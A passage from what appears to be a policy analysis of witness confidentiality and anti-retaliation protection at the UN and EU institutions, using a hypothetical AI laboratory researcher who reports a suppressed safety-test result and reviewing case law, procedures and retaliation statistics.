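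OLAF must send a person concerned a summary of the facts about them and allow at least ten working days for comments before it draws conclusions that name them. It can postpone this step to protect the confidentiality of its investigation or of a criminal inquiry. The Regulation does not require OLAF to enclose witnesses' statements with the summary. Disputes over those statements usually arise later, when the employer wants to use them to punish someone.

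In *Liyanarachchige* (2010), the UN Appeals Tribunal held that the UN could use anonymous witness statements in a disciplinary case but could not base a penalty on them alone, because the accused had no effective way to challenge them. The UN had dismissed a staff member for sexual exploitation, relying on statements from witnesses who remained anonymous even to the judges. The Tribunal found for the staff member.

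An accused person who knows the witnesses' names has a weaker claim that the process was unfair. In a 2013 case, published as *Applicant* to conceal his identity, a dismissed staff member objected that he had been unable to cross-examine his accusers. The Tribunal held that the process had still been fair because he had known the charges, who was accusing him and what they had said, and so could contest their accounts.

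ILOAT's judgments would matter more to a laboratory that sent its staff disputes there. In Judgment 2229 (2003), the tribunal held that staff must as a general rule have access to all the evidence on which their employer bases a decision against them. It allowed an exception in Judgment 3640 (2016), where an official accused of harassment had not received the witnesses' testimony. An organization may withhold testimony that its rules make confidential in order to protect third parties, but it must still tell the accused precisely what the allegations are and what the witnesses said.

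Judges can sometimes examine a document before deciding whether the other side should see it. In *Bertucci* (2011), a dispute over an appointment in which the UN had refused to produce documents, the Appeals Tribunal approved this procedure for papers that the administration claims are confidential. A tribunal could use it to decide which parts of a witness statement to black out, but the judges still could not rely on a passage that the accused had no chance to answer.

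ILOAT's exception works reasonably well when many people could have given the same account. If several members of an office heard a manager shout at a colleague, the manager can learn what the witnesses said without learning who they were. The missing result is a harder case because only someone who had seen it could say that it was missing, so telling the manager what the witness said might reveal who she was.

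### How a witness is identified without being named

The anonymity pool is the set of people who, as far as an outsider can tell, could have been the source of a report. Suppose forty people had access to a laboratory's training run but only four saw a result that was dropped. A complaint that the laboratory was rushing the run could have come from any of the forty. A report that mentions the dropped result has an anonymity pool of four, so a manager guessing at random would have a one in four chance of naming the source, instead of one in forty. If the manager is one of the four, he can rule himself out, leaving three people.

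He is unlikely to guess at random. Suppose he is not one of the four, and the researcher had objected in a meeting to dropping the result. If her objection makes him think she is three times as likely to be the source as each of the other three, he would put the probability that she is the source at 3/(3+1+1+1), or one half. Her earlier attempt to settle the matter openly would have raised that probability from one quarter.

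Computer records can reduce the pool further. Suppose the access log shows that nine of the forty people opened the evaluation folder in the week before the report arrived. If only two of those nine had also seen the dropped result, the pool falls to two. The manager may then see from the calendar that one of the two blocked out an hour, without explanation, on the day the investigators visited.

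| What the manager knows or assumes | People who fit everything so far | Chance that a random guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| The source had access to the training run | 40 | 2.5% |
| The source had seen the dropped result | 4 | 25% |
| The source opened the evaluation folder that week | 2 | 50% |
| The source was unaccounted for during the investigators' visit | 1 | 100% |

The last two steps depend on assumptions that may be false. The source may have seen the result weeks earlier and had no reason to open the folder again, and the unexplained hour may have been a medical appointment. The manager could then be sure of the wrong person and punish somebody who had said nothing. A witness's colleagues therefore also have an interest in investigators working carefully.

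Investigators control some of the clues that could identify a source. If they interview one person the day after a report arrives and nobody else for two weeks, colleagues will probably guess who made it. They can instead begin with people who know little, or hold interviews away from the office. Interviewing everyone for the same length of time would hide more, but it would take much longer. They can also ask for logs covering several months, so that nobody can tell from the request which week they are investigating.

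The content of the report is harder to disguise, because the details that identify the researcher also make her report useful. If she wrote only that safety testing had been hurried, any of her thirty-nine colleagues could have written the report, but the investigators would have little to pursue. They could ask her to describe the missing result in confidence, then use their right of access to records to look for it themselves.

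A broad search would hide what the investigators were looking for. According to OLAF's leaflet on digital forensics, its investigators may copy everything on a device that might be relevant, including personal data that turn out to be irrelevant, but will open only what bears on the case. If investigators copied the evaluation records of several training runs, they could find the missing result and ask the manager about the file itself. He could then give his technical reasons for dropping the result without needing to know who had told them where to look. If someone had deleted every copy, the investigators would again depend on the four people who had seen the result.

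## How does protection against retaliation work at the UN and in the EU?

If a manager works out who spoke to the investigators, confidentiality no longer protects the witness, who then depends on the rules against retaliation. The UN has a detailed procedure in which the administration must justify its actions, but the office that runs the procedure can only make recommendations. EU law gives officials a right not to suffer for reporting and leaves most of the procedure to the institution that employs them.

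### Who and what the UN policy covers

The UN sets out its procedure in a Secretary-General's bulletin, ST/SGB/2017/2/Rev.1, whose French text is *Protection contre les représailles des personnes qui signalent des manquements* (2017). The bulletin took effect in November 2017 and replaced *Protection against retaliation for reporting misconduct* (2017), which Secretary-General António Guterres had issued in his first month in office.

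The bulletin covers interns, UN Volunteers and staff on any contract. The January version left out consultants and individual contractors. UN News' *Secretary-General Guterres approves updated UN whistleblower protection policy* (2017) reported that Guterres had given a working group until the end of June to consider them, and the November version added them. Neither version lists the gratis personnel whom governments lend, so a researcher who stayed on her ministry's payroll might need her loan agreement to include the protection, like the duty to cooperate.

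The UN protects people who report a staff member for breaking its rules or instructing someone else to break them. It also protects people who report wrongdoing by anyone, staff or not, that would be manifestly harmful to the organization's interests, operations or governance. The person must report in good faith, as soon as possible and no more than six years after learning of the matter, and must supply information or evidence that supports a reasonable belief that the wrongdoing occurred. Spreading unsubstantiated rumours is not protected, and deliberately giving false information is itself misconduct.

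The researcher with the missing result could argue that hiding a dangerous result from the people who approve training runs harms the laboratory's governance, even if no rule mentions test results. She would need more evidence than the gap in the report, but the original file and a note of what her manager said about the schedule might be enough.

Witnesses qualify for protection more easily than people who report misconduct. They need only cooperate in good faith with an authorized investigation or audit, and they don't have to believe that anyone did anything wrong. A scientist whose doubts were too vague to count as a report would be protected once she answered investigators' questions in good faith.

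That protection does not cover testimony before a UN tribunal. The UN Ethics Office's *Protection against retaliation* lists such testimony among the activities outside the policy, along with disagreeing with management decisions and asking the Ombudsman for help. So the policy protects a staff member who tells OIOS what she saw, but not for repeating it to a tribunal judge, though other policies may help her there.

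The bulletin counts harm as retaliation only if it affects a person's employment or working conditions and is meant to punish, intimidate or injure her for the protected activity. If a manager punishes the wrong member of a small team for a report, the policy doesn't cover her, because she reported nothing, unless she cooperated with the investigation.

### Prevention before any harm

The UN can act before anyone retaliates. If OIOS thinks someone who made a report is at risk of retaliation, it informs the Ethics Office, provided she agrees. The Ethics Office then works out with her what to do. With her consent, it can ask her senior managers to monitor how she is treated, for instance by checking a sudden change in her duties or a poor appraisal.

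According to UN Today, a staff member can also start this herself by telling the head of her entity in writing that a report was made. The head must then monitor her situation. The letter also proves that the head knew about the report on a particular date, which is useful because a manager accused of retaliation may well claim that he did not know she had spoken.

Both routes require her to give up some secrecy. To watch over her, a senior manager has to know that she may be at risk, and in a unit where only four people saw the dropped result, the manager will probably guess why. Monitoring makes sense when her colleagues already suspect her or when the senior manager has little connection to the dispute. If the senior manager approved the training run, she may be safer saying nothing.

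OIOS made 10 such referrals in 2025 and 11 the year before, according to the UN Ethics Office. That is very few compared with its record caseload in 2025, even if many of those cases involved no staff member at risk. The bulletin requires OIOS to tell the Ethics Office about risks to people who make reports, but not about risks to witnesses, who may have had no choice about speaking. A joint laboratory could correct this by having investigators ask every witness, at the end of the interview, whether she wants the ethics office to know about any risk to her.

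### From complaint to finding

Suppose the laboratory copied the UN policy, and the researcher learned three months after reporting the missing result that her contract would not be renewed. She could ask the Ethics Office for protection within six months of when she knew or should have known of the decision.

In its preliminary review, the office considers whether she engaged in a protected activity and whether there is a prima facie case that the activity was a contributing factor in what happened to her, though it need not have been the main reason. The timing and a series of good appraisals before her report might be enough to make the link plausible. The office aims to finish within 30 days of receiving all the information it requested, and it met that target in every review it completed in 2025. Most complaints go no further than this stage.

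If the Ethics Office finds no prima facie case of retaliation, it may refer the complainant to the Ombudsman or warn the head of department about a management problem. The complainant then has 30 days to request a review by the alternate Chair of the Ethics Panel, which is made up of the heads of ethics offices across the UN system. In 2025 the alternate Chair was the ethics adviser of UN Women for six months, and then the director of the UN Development Programme's ethics office. The alternate Chair takes comments from the complainant and the administration and reviews the case afresh. The Ethics Office must carry out the alternate Chair's recommendations, including any to send the case to the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS).

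Once there is a prima facie case, OIOS investigates and aims to report within 120 days. If the Ethics Office sees a conflict of interest in OIOS investigating, it can recommend a different investigator to the Secretary-General. The director of the Ethics Office did this in October 2020 for Emma Reilly, a UN human rights office staff member, because he saw "at least an appearance" of a conflict (UN Dispute Tribunal, *Judgment No. UNDT/2023/122*, 2023), but the administration sent her case to OIOS anyway.

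During the investigation, the Ethics Office can recommend suspending the disputed decision, moving the complainant or changing her reporting line with her consent, or putting a staff member on special leave with full pay. The Secretary-General again decides whether to take these interim measures. Suspension would matter most for the researcher, because a contract that expires during the investigation is hard to restore.

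The Ethics Office then reviews the evidence. The administration must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the protected activity, or that the action was not meant to punish, intimidate or injure her. In *Molari*, the Appeals Tribunal explained that this standard requires the facts to be highly probable, not just more likely than not. If the administration does not meet it, the Ethics Office must conclude that retaliation occurred.

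A budget paper abolishing the researcher's post would probably meet the standard if it was written before her report, but a manager's statement that her work had recently declined probably would not if her appraisals showed no decline. If the evidence leaves real doubt, she wins. But in ordinary cases before the UN tribunals, staff who allege an improper motive usually have to prove it.

Because the bulletin joins its two tests with "or", the administration needs to prove only one of them. The first concerns what would have happened anyway, which documents can often settle. The second concerns a manager's purpose, which is much harder to establish. The UN Ethics Office's report on 2025 joins the tests with "and", so the administration would have to prove both. Only the bulletin has legal force, but an organization copying the policy would do well to adopt the office's version. Otherwise,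 a manager who sincerely believed he was protecting the team from a disruptive colleague could escape a finding of retaliation, even though the disruption came from her report.

If the Ethics Office finds retaliation, it can recommend that the head of department cancel the retaliatory decision, reinstate the complainant, or move her to another job if she asks. It can also recommend moving the person accused of retaliating, subject to his procedural rights. For consultants and contractors, the remedies cannot extend a contract beyond its original end date. The list of remedies is not exhaustive, but it does not mention money. The head of department has 30 days to respond. If the Ethics Office is dissatisfied, it can go to the Secretary-General, who has another 30 days.

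Those targets add up to 210 days, excluding the time needed to collect information for the preliminary review and to reach a finding after the investigation, which has no deadline. A researcher on a three-year secondment could spend a large part of the secondment waiting.

### What a tribunal can review

The UN tribunals can review only administrative decisions, those with direct legal consequences for someone's terms of employment. It was once unclear whether the Ethics Office makes such decisions. In *UNDT/2011/063, Hunt-Matthes* (2011), a UN Dispute Tribunal judge held that it does, because the office's conclusion directly affected the complainant's rights.

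The UN Appeals Tribunal took the opposite view. When a staff member named Gehr challenged the Ethics Office's finding that he had no prima facie case, and the time it took to reach it, the Tribunal held that the finding was only a recommendation with no legal consequences for him, and overturned the judgment in his favour. It kept to that view in the Wasserstrom case in 2014 and again in *2016-UNAT-673, Nquyen-Kropp & Postica* (2016), even though it accepted in the later case that the Ethics Office had failed in its duty to make a recommendation. The 2017 bulletin now states explicitly that staff cannot challenge recommendations by the Ethics Office or the alternate Chair.

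The UN Appeals Tribunal gives the fullest explanation in *2021-UNAT-1079, Reilly* (2021). The Ethics Office had accepted two of the seven activities Reilly listed as protected but found no prima facie case of retaliation, and two alternate Chairs in turn agreed. The Tribunal reasoned that the complainant should challenge the retaliation itself, because it has legal consequences, while the Ethics Office can only recommend, advise and refer.

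The Tribunal's answer is sound for someone whose contract ends, because she has a decision to contest, and a judge can reinstate her or award compensation without the Ethics Office's help. But a finding of no prima facie case still deprives her of an investigation at the UN's expense and, if the administration cannot justify itself, a finding in her favour. The answer also works poorly for people whose managers stop inviting them to meetings or give them dull work, because each act on its own might not count as a decision.

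A complainant who waits for the Ethics Office's answer may lose the chance to have the tribunal hear her case. Staff have six months to approach the Ethics Office, but normally only 60 days from learning of a decision to request a management evaluation, the internal review that comes before most tribunal cases. The bulletin does not suspend the 60-day deadline, so she should start both procedures at once.

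| Decision or finding | Time limit for making it | Can the complainant challenge it before a tribunal? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Office's preliminary finding | 30 days from receiving all the information | No, but the alternate Chair can review a finding of no prima facie case |
| Alternate Chair's recommendation | None | No |
| Ethics Office's finding after investigation | None | No |
| Head of department's response to the recommendations | 30 days | Yes, if it directly affects her terms of employment |
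| Secretary-General's response, if the Ethics Office takes the matter further | 30 days | Yes, on the same condition |
| The retaliatory decision itself | None | Yes, within the ordinary deadlines |

A complainant can challenge what the administration does about a recommendation if it directly affects their terms of employment. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Applicant v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2020) suggests that such a challenge may achieve little. A staff member had complained of retaliation in December 2013, and the Ethics Office found no prima facie case. He obtained a new document in 2016, OIOS investigated, and in November 2017 the Ethics Office concluded that his transfer out of his unit had been retaliation. It recommended trying to find him another post, clarifying his lapsed certificate as a training instructor, training managers, protecting him from further retaliation,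 and referring his supervisor for possible discipline "or other action".

The administration offered the staff member two posts in the same section. He declined because he would still have worked under a section chief who, he said, had taken part in the retaliation. He described the section as a "closed ecosystem" where people stay until they retire. The Tribunal held that the UN had done what the Ethics Office asked, because the Ethics Office had recommended only that "efforts be made". It counted counselling and management training for the supervisor as "other action". It would not consider the alleged failure to protect him from further retaliation, because he had not identified a specific decision that directly affected his employment.

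He won his complaint but lost the later dispute over what it entitled him to, in large part because of how the ethics office's recommendations were worded. An ethics office that wants judges to enforce its recommendations should specify the post, the date and the manager who must have no authority over the complainant.

The administration can also reject recommendations outright, as it did with those another alternate Chair made in Reilly's favour in March 2020. In the UN Dispute Tribunal's *UNDT/2023/121, Reilly* (2023), the judge agreed to review the refusal but upheld it. She accepted that the alternate Chair had gone beyond the matters referred to him, had not asked the administration for comments, and had recommended remedies before any investigation had established retaliation. She also found that the senior official who refused had lacked the legal authority to do so, but did not think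 this invalidated the refusal. Reilly appealed, and the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2025-UNAT-1559* (2025) takes precedence over the 2023 ruling wherever the two differ.

### Reporting outside the UN

UN staff may not normally share unpublished official information with outsiders, under Staff Regulation 1.2(i). Despite that rule, the bulletin protects someone who reports misconduct to a person or body outside the internal channels if she meets all of these conditions:

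- The report is necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or violations of national or international law.
- She cannot use the internal channels, for one of three reasons: she has grounds to believe that the people she should report to would retaliate against her; they would be likely to conceal or destroy the evidence; or she has already reported the same information internally and the UN has not told her in writing, within six months, where the matter stands.
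- She accepts no payment or other benefit from anyone for the report.

The bulletin does not limit whom she may tell, so in principle she could go to a journalist, a national regulator or a foreign government. Qualifying for protection would be harder. A test result suggesting that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen looks like evidence of a threat to public health and safety. But the laboratory could argue that a model still in training endangers nobody until someone releases or steals it, so her report was not necessary to avoid a threat.

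The second condition may be even harder to meet. The internal channels include OIOS, the head of department and human resources, so fearing her own manager might not be enough. If she reports internally first, she may have to wait six months before reporting externally, and a training run could finish in that time. A short letter confirming that the matter is under review would seem to prevent her from relying on the delay. The provision also covers only reports of misconduct, so a scientist who thinks her colleagues are honestly wrong about a danger has no protection for telling the public, however serious the danger.

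The Government Accountability Project (2017), an American organization that supports whistleblowers, welcomed the stronger protection in the January 2017 policy. But it judged that the policy still did not meet the standards required for the United States to pay its full contribution to the UN.

### What EU officials can rely on

Article 22a of the Staff Regulations contains both officials' duty to report and the EU's promise to protect those who do. An official who reports under it "shall not suffer any prejudicial effects on the part of the institution", provided that she acted reasonably and honestly, even if she turns out to be wrong.

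An EU official may choose whom to tell, and she can go straight to OLAF. The EU's General Court confirmed this in *Bermejo Garde v EESC* (2014), a case between an official and the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. *The Draft Revision of the Whistleblowing Internal Rules Falls Drastically Short*, by the trade union Renouveau et Démocratie, summarizes paragraph 67 of the judgment as saying that an official can go to OLAF without involving a superior, and that nobody may infer from this that she acted less reasonably or honestly. This helps an official whose superior is the problem, because the institution could otherwise use her choice of channel to attack her good faith.

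Article 22b protects an official who reports information to the presidents of the Commission, the Council, the Parliament or the Court of Auditors, or to the European Ombudsman. She must honestly and reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. She must also have reported it first to OLAF or her own institution and allowed that body the time it set for acting. The body must tell her within 60 days how long that period is. She need not wait if she can show that the period is unreasonable in the circumstances.

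These conditions are easier to meet than the UN's, since the researcher does not have to prove that the public is in danger or that the internal channels failed. But everyone on the list belongs to the EU, so Article 22b would not protect her if she went to a national safety regulator or a newspaper.

Article 22c requires each institution to adopt internal rules for keeping whistleblowers informed, protecting their interests and privacy, and handling their complaints about how they were treated. Article 24, an older and broader provision, obliges the EU to help officials who are threatened, insulted or attacked because of their work, and in some cases to compensate them. An official who is refused help can file a complaint with her institution under Article 90 and then go to the General Court. She does not need an ethics office to decide first that her case deserves investigation, as she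 would at the UN, but these articles do not require the institution to disprove retaliation.

The European Parliament's *Internal Rules Implementing Article 22c of the Staff Regulations*, adopted in December 2015, apply to trainees and national experts as well as staff. The administration must take reasonable steps to move whistleblowers who want another post and must ensure that they do not lose out in appraisals or promotion. It must answer requests for help under Article 24 within two months, and must normally answer Article 90 complaints in the same time. Whistleblowers may not act anonymously, but the Parliament keeps their identity confidential.

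The Parliament's rules define a whistleblower as someone who informs a superior, with one exception for financial irregularities. On its own, that definition would exclude an official who reported directly to OLAF. The Staff Regulations take precedence, so Article 22a would still protect her, but she might have to argue for the practical help available to whistleblowers under the internal rules.

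### The gap with the EU's own directive

Directive 2019/1937 requires EU member states to protect people, including those at private companies, who report breaches of EU law in many fields. It does not replace the Staff Regulations inside the EU institutions. In several respects, it protects workers elsewhere better than the Staff Regulations protect EU officials.

The Directive and the Staff Regulations differ most on public disclosure. Under Article 15 of the Directive, a person may go public if she has reported through the proper channels and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The Staff Regulations have no equivalent, so an official who went to the press would have to rely on her freedom of expression, which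 a court would later weigh against her duty of discretion.

The Directive also puts the burden of proof on the employer once a worker shows that she reported and then suffered harm. The law then presumes retaliation, and whoever took the harmful measure must prove that it had justified grounds. Employers must generally give her feedback within three months, while an EU institution may take the first 60 days to work out how long it will need. The tests for honesty differ less. The Directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting. Renouveau et Démocratie's *Whistleblower protection* (2026) argues that the institutions should therefore presume good faith and leave the administration to disprove it.

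The Commission has accepted part of this criticism. In 2026 its human resources department sent staff representatives a draft revision of its internal whistleblowing rules. According to the note launching the internal consultation, as quoted by Renouveau et Démocratie, the Commission proposed the revision because its justice department had found that the existing guidelines "should be amended and aligned, on certain aspects, with the Directive". This wording implies a limited update.

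The union, which is a party to the negotiations and argues for its own side, wanted much more. Its main legal objection is to draft Article 6, which allows staff to report to OLAF, "for instance" if they think their superiors are involved in wrongdoing or fear a breach of confidentiality. The union argues that an official who used this route would seem to be accusing her superiors, although Article 22a lets her choose it without giving a reason. It also reports that some managers have recently claimed that the duty of loyalty requires staff to report internally first.

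The union exaggerates in claiming that the draft effectively requires officials to cast suspicion on their superiors, because an example does not limit a right. But if managers are already misreading the rule, the examples are likely to encourage them. The Commission could fix this by deleting the examples or stating that staff do not have to give a reason for choosing OLAF.

The union also complains that the draft does nothing about fear of retaliation. It points out that OLAF received no whistleblower referrals between 2021 and 2024, which it takes as proof that trust has collapsed. Some officials may have reported to their superiors instead, as Article 22a allows, so the figure does not prove this. The union proposes giving a role to the Chief Confidential Counsellor, an office that the Commission created for harassment cases and attached directly to a commissioner. The counsellor received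 300 referrals in a single year. Harassment is a different and probably more common problem, but the referrals are some evidence that staff will use an office they believe to be independent of their managers.

The union published these objections when the text was still a draft awaiting negotiation, so the final wording may differ. The union expects the EU's agencies and joint undertakings (partnerships the EU sets up with industry or member states, often for research) to adopt the same rules as the Commission.

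## What does the record of retaliation show?

UN staff ask for help against retaliation more often than they used to, but the Ethics Office seldom finds that it happened. The EU institutions publish so little about their cases that outsiders cannot judge how well they protect people. Official figures also leave out many alleged cases, because most UN staff who say they suffered retaliation never reported it.

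### Complaints in the UN Secretariat

The UN Ethics Office received 284 enquiries about retaliation in 2025. Most of them (182) were requests for advice, and 72 led to a preliminary review. Both of these numbers have roughly doubled since 2021.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 | 954 |
| Requests for advice | 84 | 81 | 115 | 134 | 182 | 596 |
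| Preliminary reviews started | 37 | 50 | 54 | 56 | 72 | 269 |
| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 223 |
| Prima facie cases | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 39 |
| Findings of retaliation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

Over the five years, prima facie cases equalled about 17 per cent of completed reviews, and findings of retaliation about 6 per cent (arithmetic). Many cases run from one year into the next, so these are not strict success rates. Of the five findings in 2025, three came from cases that began in 2023 and one from a case that began in 2024.

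The share of complaints that pass the first stage varies, from 3 of 40 in 2023 to 12 of 55 in 2024. With so few cases, a handful of strong complaints could account for the difference. Complainants' odds are much better once OIOS has investigated. The Ethics Office received ten investigation reports in 2025 and found retaliation in five of those cases.

At the end of 2025, 23 preliminary reviews were unfinished, up from five a year earlier. Eight complainants abandoned or withdrew their requests in 2025.

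The rise in enquiries may have causes other than an increase in retaliation. The office publicized its services in 134 outreach sessions in 2025, and the UN has been planning to cut posts. Someone who loses her job soon after giving evidence has reason to ask whether the two are connected, even if her post would have been cut anyway.

Reviewers overturn roughly one in six of the initial decisions they review. The director of the Ethics Office, as Chair of the Ethics Panel, reviews decisions by the ethics offices of other UN bodies. Between 2021 and 2025 the Chair reversed 7 of 40, including 4 in 2025. The alternate Chair, who reviews the Secretariat's own decisions, reversed 6 and upheld 29. The alternate Chair's totals are incomplete because the 2025 figures leave out older cases decided that year, including two reversals.

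### The 2018 review of 28 organizations

*Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018) is the fullest attempt to look beyond formal complaints. Cronin and Afifi, who were inspectors at the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), covered 28 organizations.

The inspectors scored 23 written policies against 22 indicators of good practice. They drew the indicators from 27 laws, guides and studies, with help from an outside academic expert. The organizations could contest their scores, and the inspectors changed about a third of them, mostly upwards. Even so, no policy fully met all five of the inspectors' criteria.

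The inspectors and their team also interviewed 408 people, 17 of whom had reported misconduct or retaliation, and ran a staff survey in late 2017 that drew 15,862 replies. The organizations had more than 150,000 personnel, so perhaps a tenth answered. Because the survey was voluntary, people with a bad experience may have been more inclined to reply, though the most frightened may have stayed away.

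Of the respondents, 45 per cent said they had witnessed misconduct in the previous five years, and fewer than half of those had reported it. The inspectors compared this with an international survey of employees in which the median reporting rate was 59 per cent. Respondents who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

| Reason for not reporting misconduct | Share of those who did not report |
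|---|---|
| Did not trust that anyone would take meaningful action | 66% |
| Lacked confidence in confidentiality and protection | 56% |
| The person was senior or influential | 50% |
| Lacked confidence that the system was efficient or effective | 49% |
| Feared for job or career | 41% |
| Feared retaliation | 39% |

More of them doubted that reporting would achieve anything than feared being punished for it. An organization can therefore discourage reporting without punishing anyone, by not telling staff what happened to earlier reports. The UN's rule that people who report misconduct have no general right to learn the outcome probably makes this worse.

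Witnesses with more secure jobs were also more likely to report what they saw. About 51 per cent of those with permanent or continuing contracts had done so, compared with 47 per cent of those on fixed-term contracts, 39 per cent on temporary ones, and 37 per cent of consultants, interns and others without staff status. A laboratory that relied on short contracts and borrowed scientists could therefore expect fewer witnesses to report.

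Cronin and Afifi report that 12.8 per cent of respondents who had reported misconduct, or taken part in an audit or investigation, suffered retaliation for it. This rate would make the UN system unusually safe compared with the 33 per cent in the private sector and 41 per cent in the public sector found by the international survey, but it is hard to reconcile with the inspectors' other numbers. They state that 760 respondents had reported retaliation, and that these were 40 per cent of those who had experienced it, which implies a total of about 1,900 people. If those 1,900 were 12.8 per cent of the respondents who had reported misconduct or taken part in an audit or investigation, nearly 15,000 of the 15,862 respondents must have done so. Yet the percentages in the inspectors' survey imply that only about 3,400 had reported misconduct.

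Unless nearly everyone else had cooperated with an audit or investigation, the real rate among people who spoke up was probably well above 12.8 per cent. But some of the 1,900 may have been describing mistreatment unrelated to reporting, and the real rate cannot be determined from the published figures.

The organizations' own records for 2012 to 2016 contain only 278 formal complaints of retaliation, although the review gives 292 elsewhere. Ethics or oversight offices found a prima facie case in 62, and investigators substantiated 20, about 7 per cent of all complaints. The Secretariat's figure for 2021 to 2025 is similar, at 6 per cent. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure covers many organizations, but it gives no sign that the Secretariat's stronger 2017 policy made complaints more likely to succeed.

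Part of the gap between 278 complaints and 760 respondents comes from where people reported retaliation. Only about a quarter of those who reported it went to an ethics office, while 46 per cent told their immediate supervisor. Ethics offices and internal oversight each satisfied 29 per cent of the people who used them. People who went outside the organization were the most satisfied, at 62 per cent, but there were only about 20 of them (our calculation).

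Staff who took their employer to a tribunal did better, winning 56 per cent of 41 retaliation-related cases at first instance, including 14 of the 21 at ILOAT. At the UN Appeals Tribunal, they won only 5 of 31 cases. The inspectors counted every ILOAT case in which retaliation was even a secondary allegation, so a staff member could win on a procedural flaw without proving retaliation. This weakens the ILOAT result as evidence for the inspectors' conclusion that organizations need an independent appeal against an ethics office's refusal to find a prima facie case.

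Among the 17 people whose cases the inspectors studied, those who had reported someone more senior nearly always suffered retaliation, and more than half of them resigned or lost their contracts. Of the three who had reported someone of equal or lower rank, one suffered retaliation and all kept their jobs.

The organizations replied jointly in December 2018. They welcomed the review but called its benchmarks "arguable" and complained that it gave too much weight to self-described whistleblowers whose claims had no merit. The Joint Inspection Unit (2019) answered that it had based every recommendation on at least two sources of data and none on the 17 cases. It also objected to any suggestion that it had told the organizations who the 17 people were.

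The JIU has the stronger argument in this exchange. If the organizations did not know who had spoken to the inspectors, they could hardly know that those people's claims had failed. Some may have guessed who the interviewees were, since the inspectors found many of them through the ethics offices. But the organizations had a stronger case on resources, because all but the largest ethics offices had between one and four staff, and retaliation was only part of their work.

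Several organizations told the JIU that they had revised their policies in 2018 or were doing so, and some were considering allowing appeals against a refusal to find a prima facie case. By 2025, at least two agencies had an outside review of this kind. The UN Ethics Office reviewed one decision from the International Civil Aviation Organization and one from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). But only a new survey with the same questions could show whether staff are less afraid, and the inspectors had recommended one every two years.

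### What the OLAF figure counts

In a resolution of 29 April 2026 on the Commission's accounts, the European Parliament (2026) notes that between 2021 and 2024 Commission staff reported no cases to OLAF "where the source qualified as a whistleblower". The staff union Renouveau et Démocratie cites this figure against the Commission.

That count leaves out officials who reported within the Commission and staff of every other EU institution. It probably also leaves out anonymous messages, because OLAF could not tell whether officials had sent them. The resolution also does not explain who decided whether a source qualified, or by what test.

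In its resolution, Parliament regretted that the Commission had supplied no figures for the other channels, and concluded that without them it could not assess whether the system worked. The union's claim that Parliament denounced a systemic failure overstates this. Parliament also asked for details of every case from 2021 to 2025, with the channel used, the follow-up and the employment status of the person who reported. Employment status would be the most useful, since it could show whether people kept their jobs.

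Even so, zero is strikingly low for an employer of more than 30,000 people, though earlier counts were also low. According to a Commission reply that the union quotes, OLAF registered only five internal whistleblowing cases about Commission staff between 2015 and 2019, and investigated one. The European Parliament also recorded no whistleblower cases at the European Ombudsman's office in 2024, but a year without one means little in such a small office.

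The resolution also reports that Commission staff made 54 requests for help under Article 24 of the Staff Regulations between 2021 and 2024, and that the Commission opened an administrative inquiry in only eight cases. Parliament described the rest as dismissed without follow-up, which may be too harsh, because the Commission can help a staff member without opening an inquiry. The passage is mainly about harassment, so the figures are weak evidence of how whistleblowers are treated.

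The data may still appear. In its *Follow-up to the discharge for the 2024 financial year*, published in June 2026, the European Commission postponed its replies to Parliament's specific requests until later in the year.

### Weak complaints, or a bar set too high?

The low success rate of retaliation complaints at the UN has two plausible explanations. Many complaints may be weak, because people lose jobs and promotions for ordinary reasons, and someone who once reported misconduct may wrongly believe that the report was the cause. Or the test may be too strict, so that the Ethics Office turns away people who did suffer retaliation but cannot show the link because they can't see how their managers made the decision.

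Both explanations can produce the same statistics. In a hypothetical set of 100 complaints, the office accepts 17, roughly the Secretariat's rate. The other numbers in this example are invented.

| | Mostly weak complaints | Bar set too high |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 100 | 100 |
| Genuine cases among them | 20 | 60 |
| Complaints the office accepts | 17, of which 16 are genuine | 17, all genuine |
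| Genuine cases among the 83 it rejects | 4 | 43 |

An annual report would look the same in both situations, but about 5 per cent of the complainants whose cases were rejected would be genuine victims in the first situation, and about 52 per cent in the second.

The reversal rate of one in six does not establish how often the original decisions were wrong. Only complainants who ask for a review get one, and they may have stronger cases than the rest. The reviewers also head ethics offices and apply much the same test, so they can catch mistakes in applying it but are unlikely to notice if the test itself is too demanding.

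A better check would be for outside reviewers to reread a random sample of rejected complaints without knowing the result. The Ethics Office could also publish its reasons for rejection. If it rejected most complaints because the person had never reported misconduct or cooperated with investigators, the problem would be the policy's scope. If it usually found no link between the report and the harm, the evidence complainants can obtain would matter more. The office could also follow rejected complainants for two years and compare the share who kept their jobs with the share among colleagues on similar contracts who had not complained.

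Cronin and Afifi found that seven small organizations accepted no retaliation complaints as prima facie cases between 2012 and 2016, while medium-sized organizations accepted 41 per cent and large ones 20 per cent. Differences in the quality of complaints are unlikely to explain all of this variation, although the small organizations may have had very few complaints to judge. A joint laboratory would probably be closer in size to these small organizations than to the Secretariat.

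On the other hand, the Ethics Office found no retaliation in five of the ten OIOS-investigated cases that ended in 2025. If it applied the rule strictly, the administration had clear and convincing proof in those five, so the first stage must have let through some complaints that were not overwhelming. But the inspectors had found that some organizations disregarded the employer's burden of proof in practice, which means a complainant there can pass the first stage and still have to prove her case herself.

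### Four cases

The best-known cases show where protection can fail, but they are not typical, since people heard of them partly because they went badly.

Artjon Shkurtaj ran operations in North Korea for the UN Development Programme (UNDP) until 2006. He said he had warned his superiors about counterfeit dollars in the office safe and irregular payments in hard currency. His employment ended in 2007, and he complained to the UN Ethics Office. Its director, Robert Benson, thought there was a prima facie case of retaliation, but his office covered the Secretariat, not UNDP, which had its own administration. Benson asked UNDP to let him take the case anyway.

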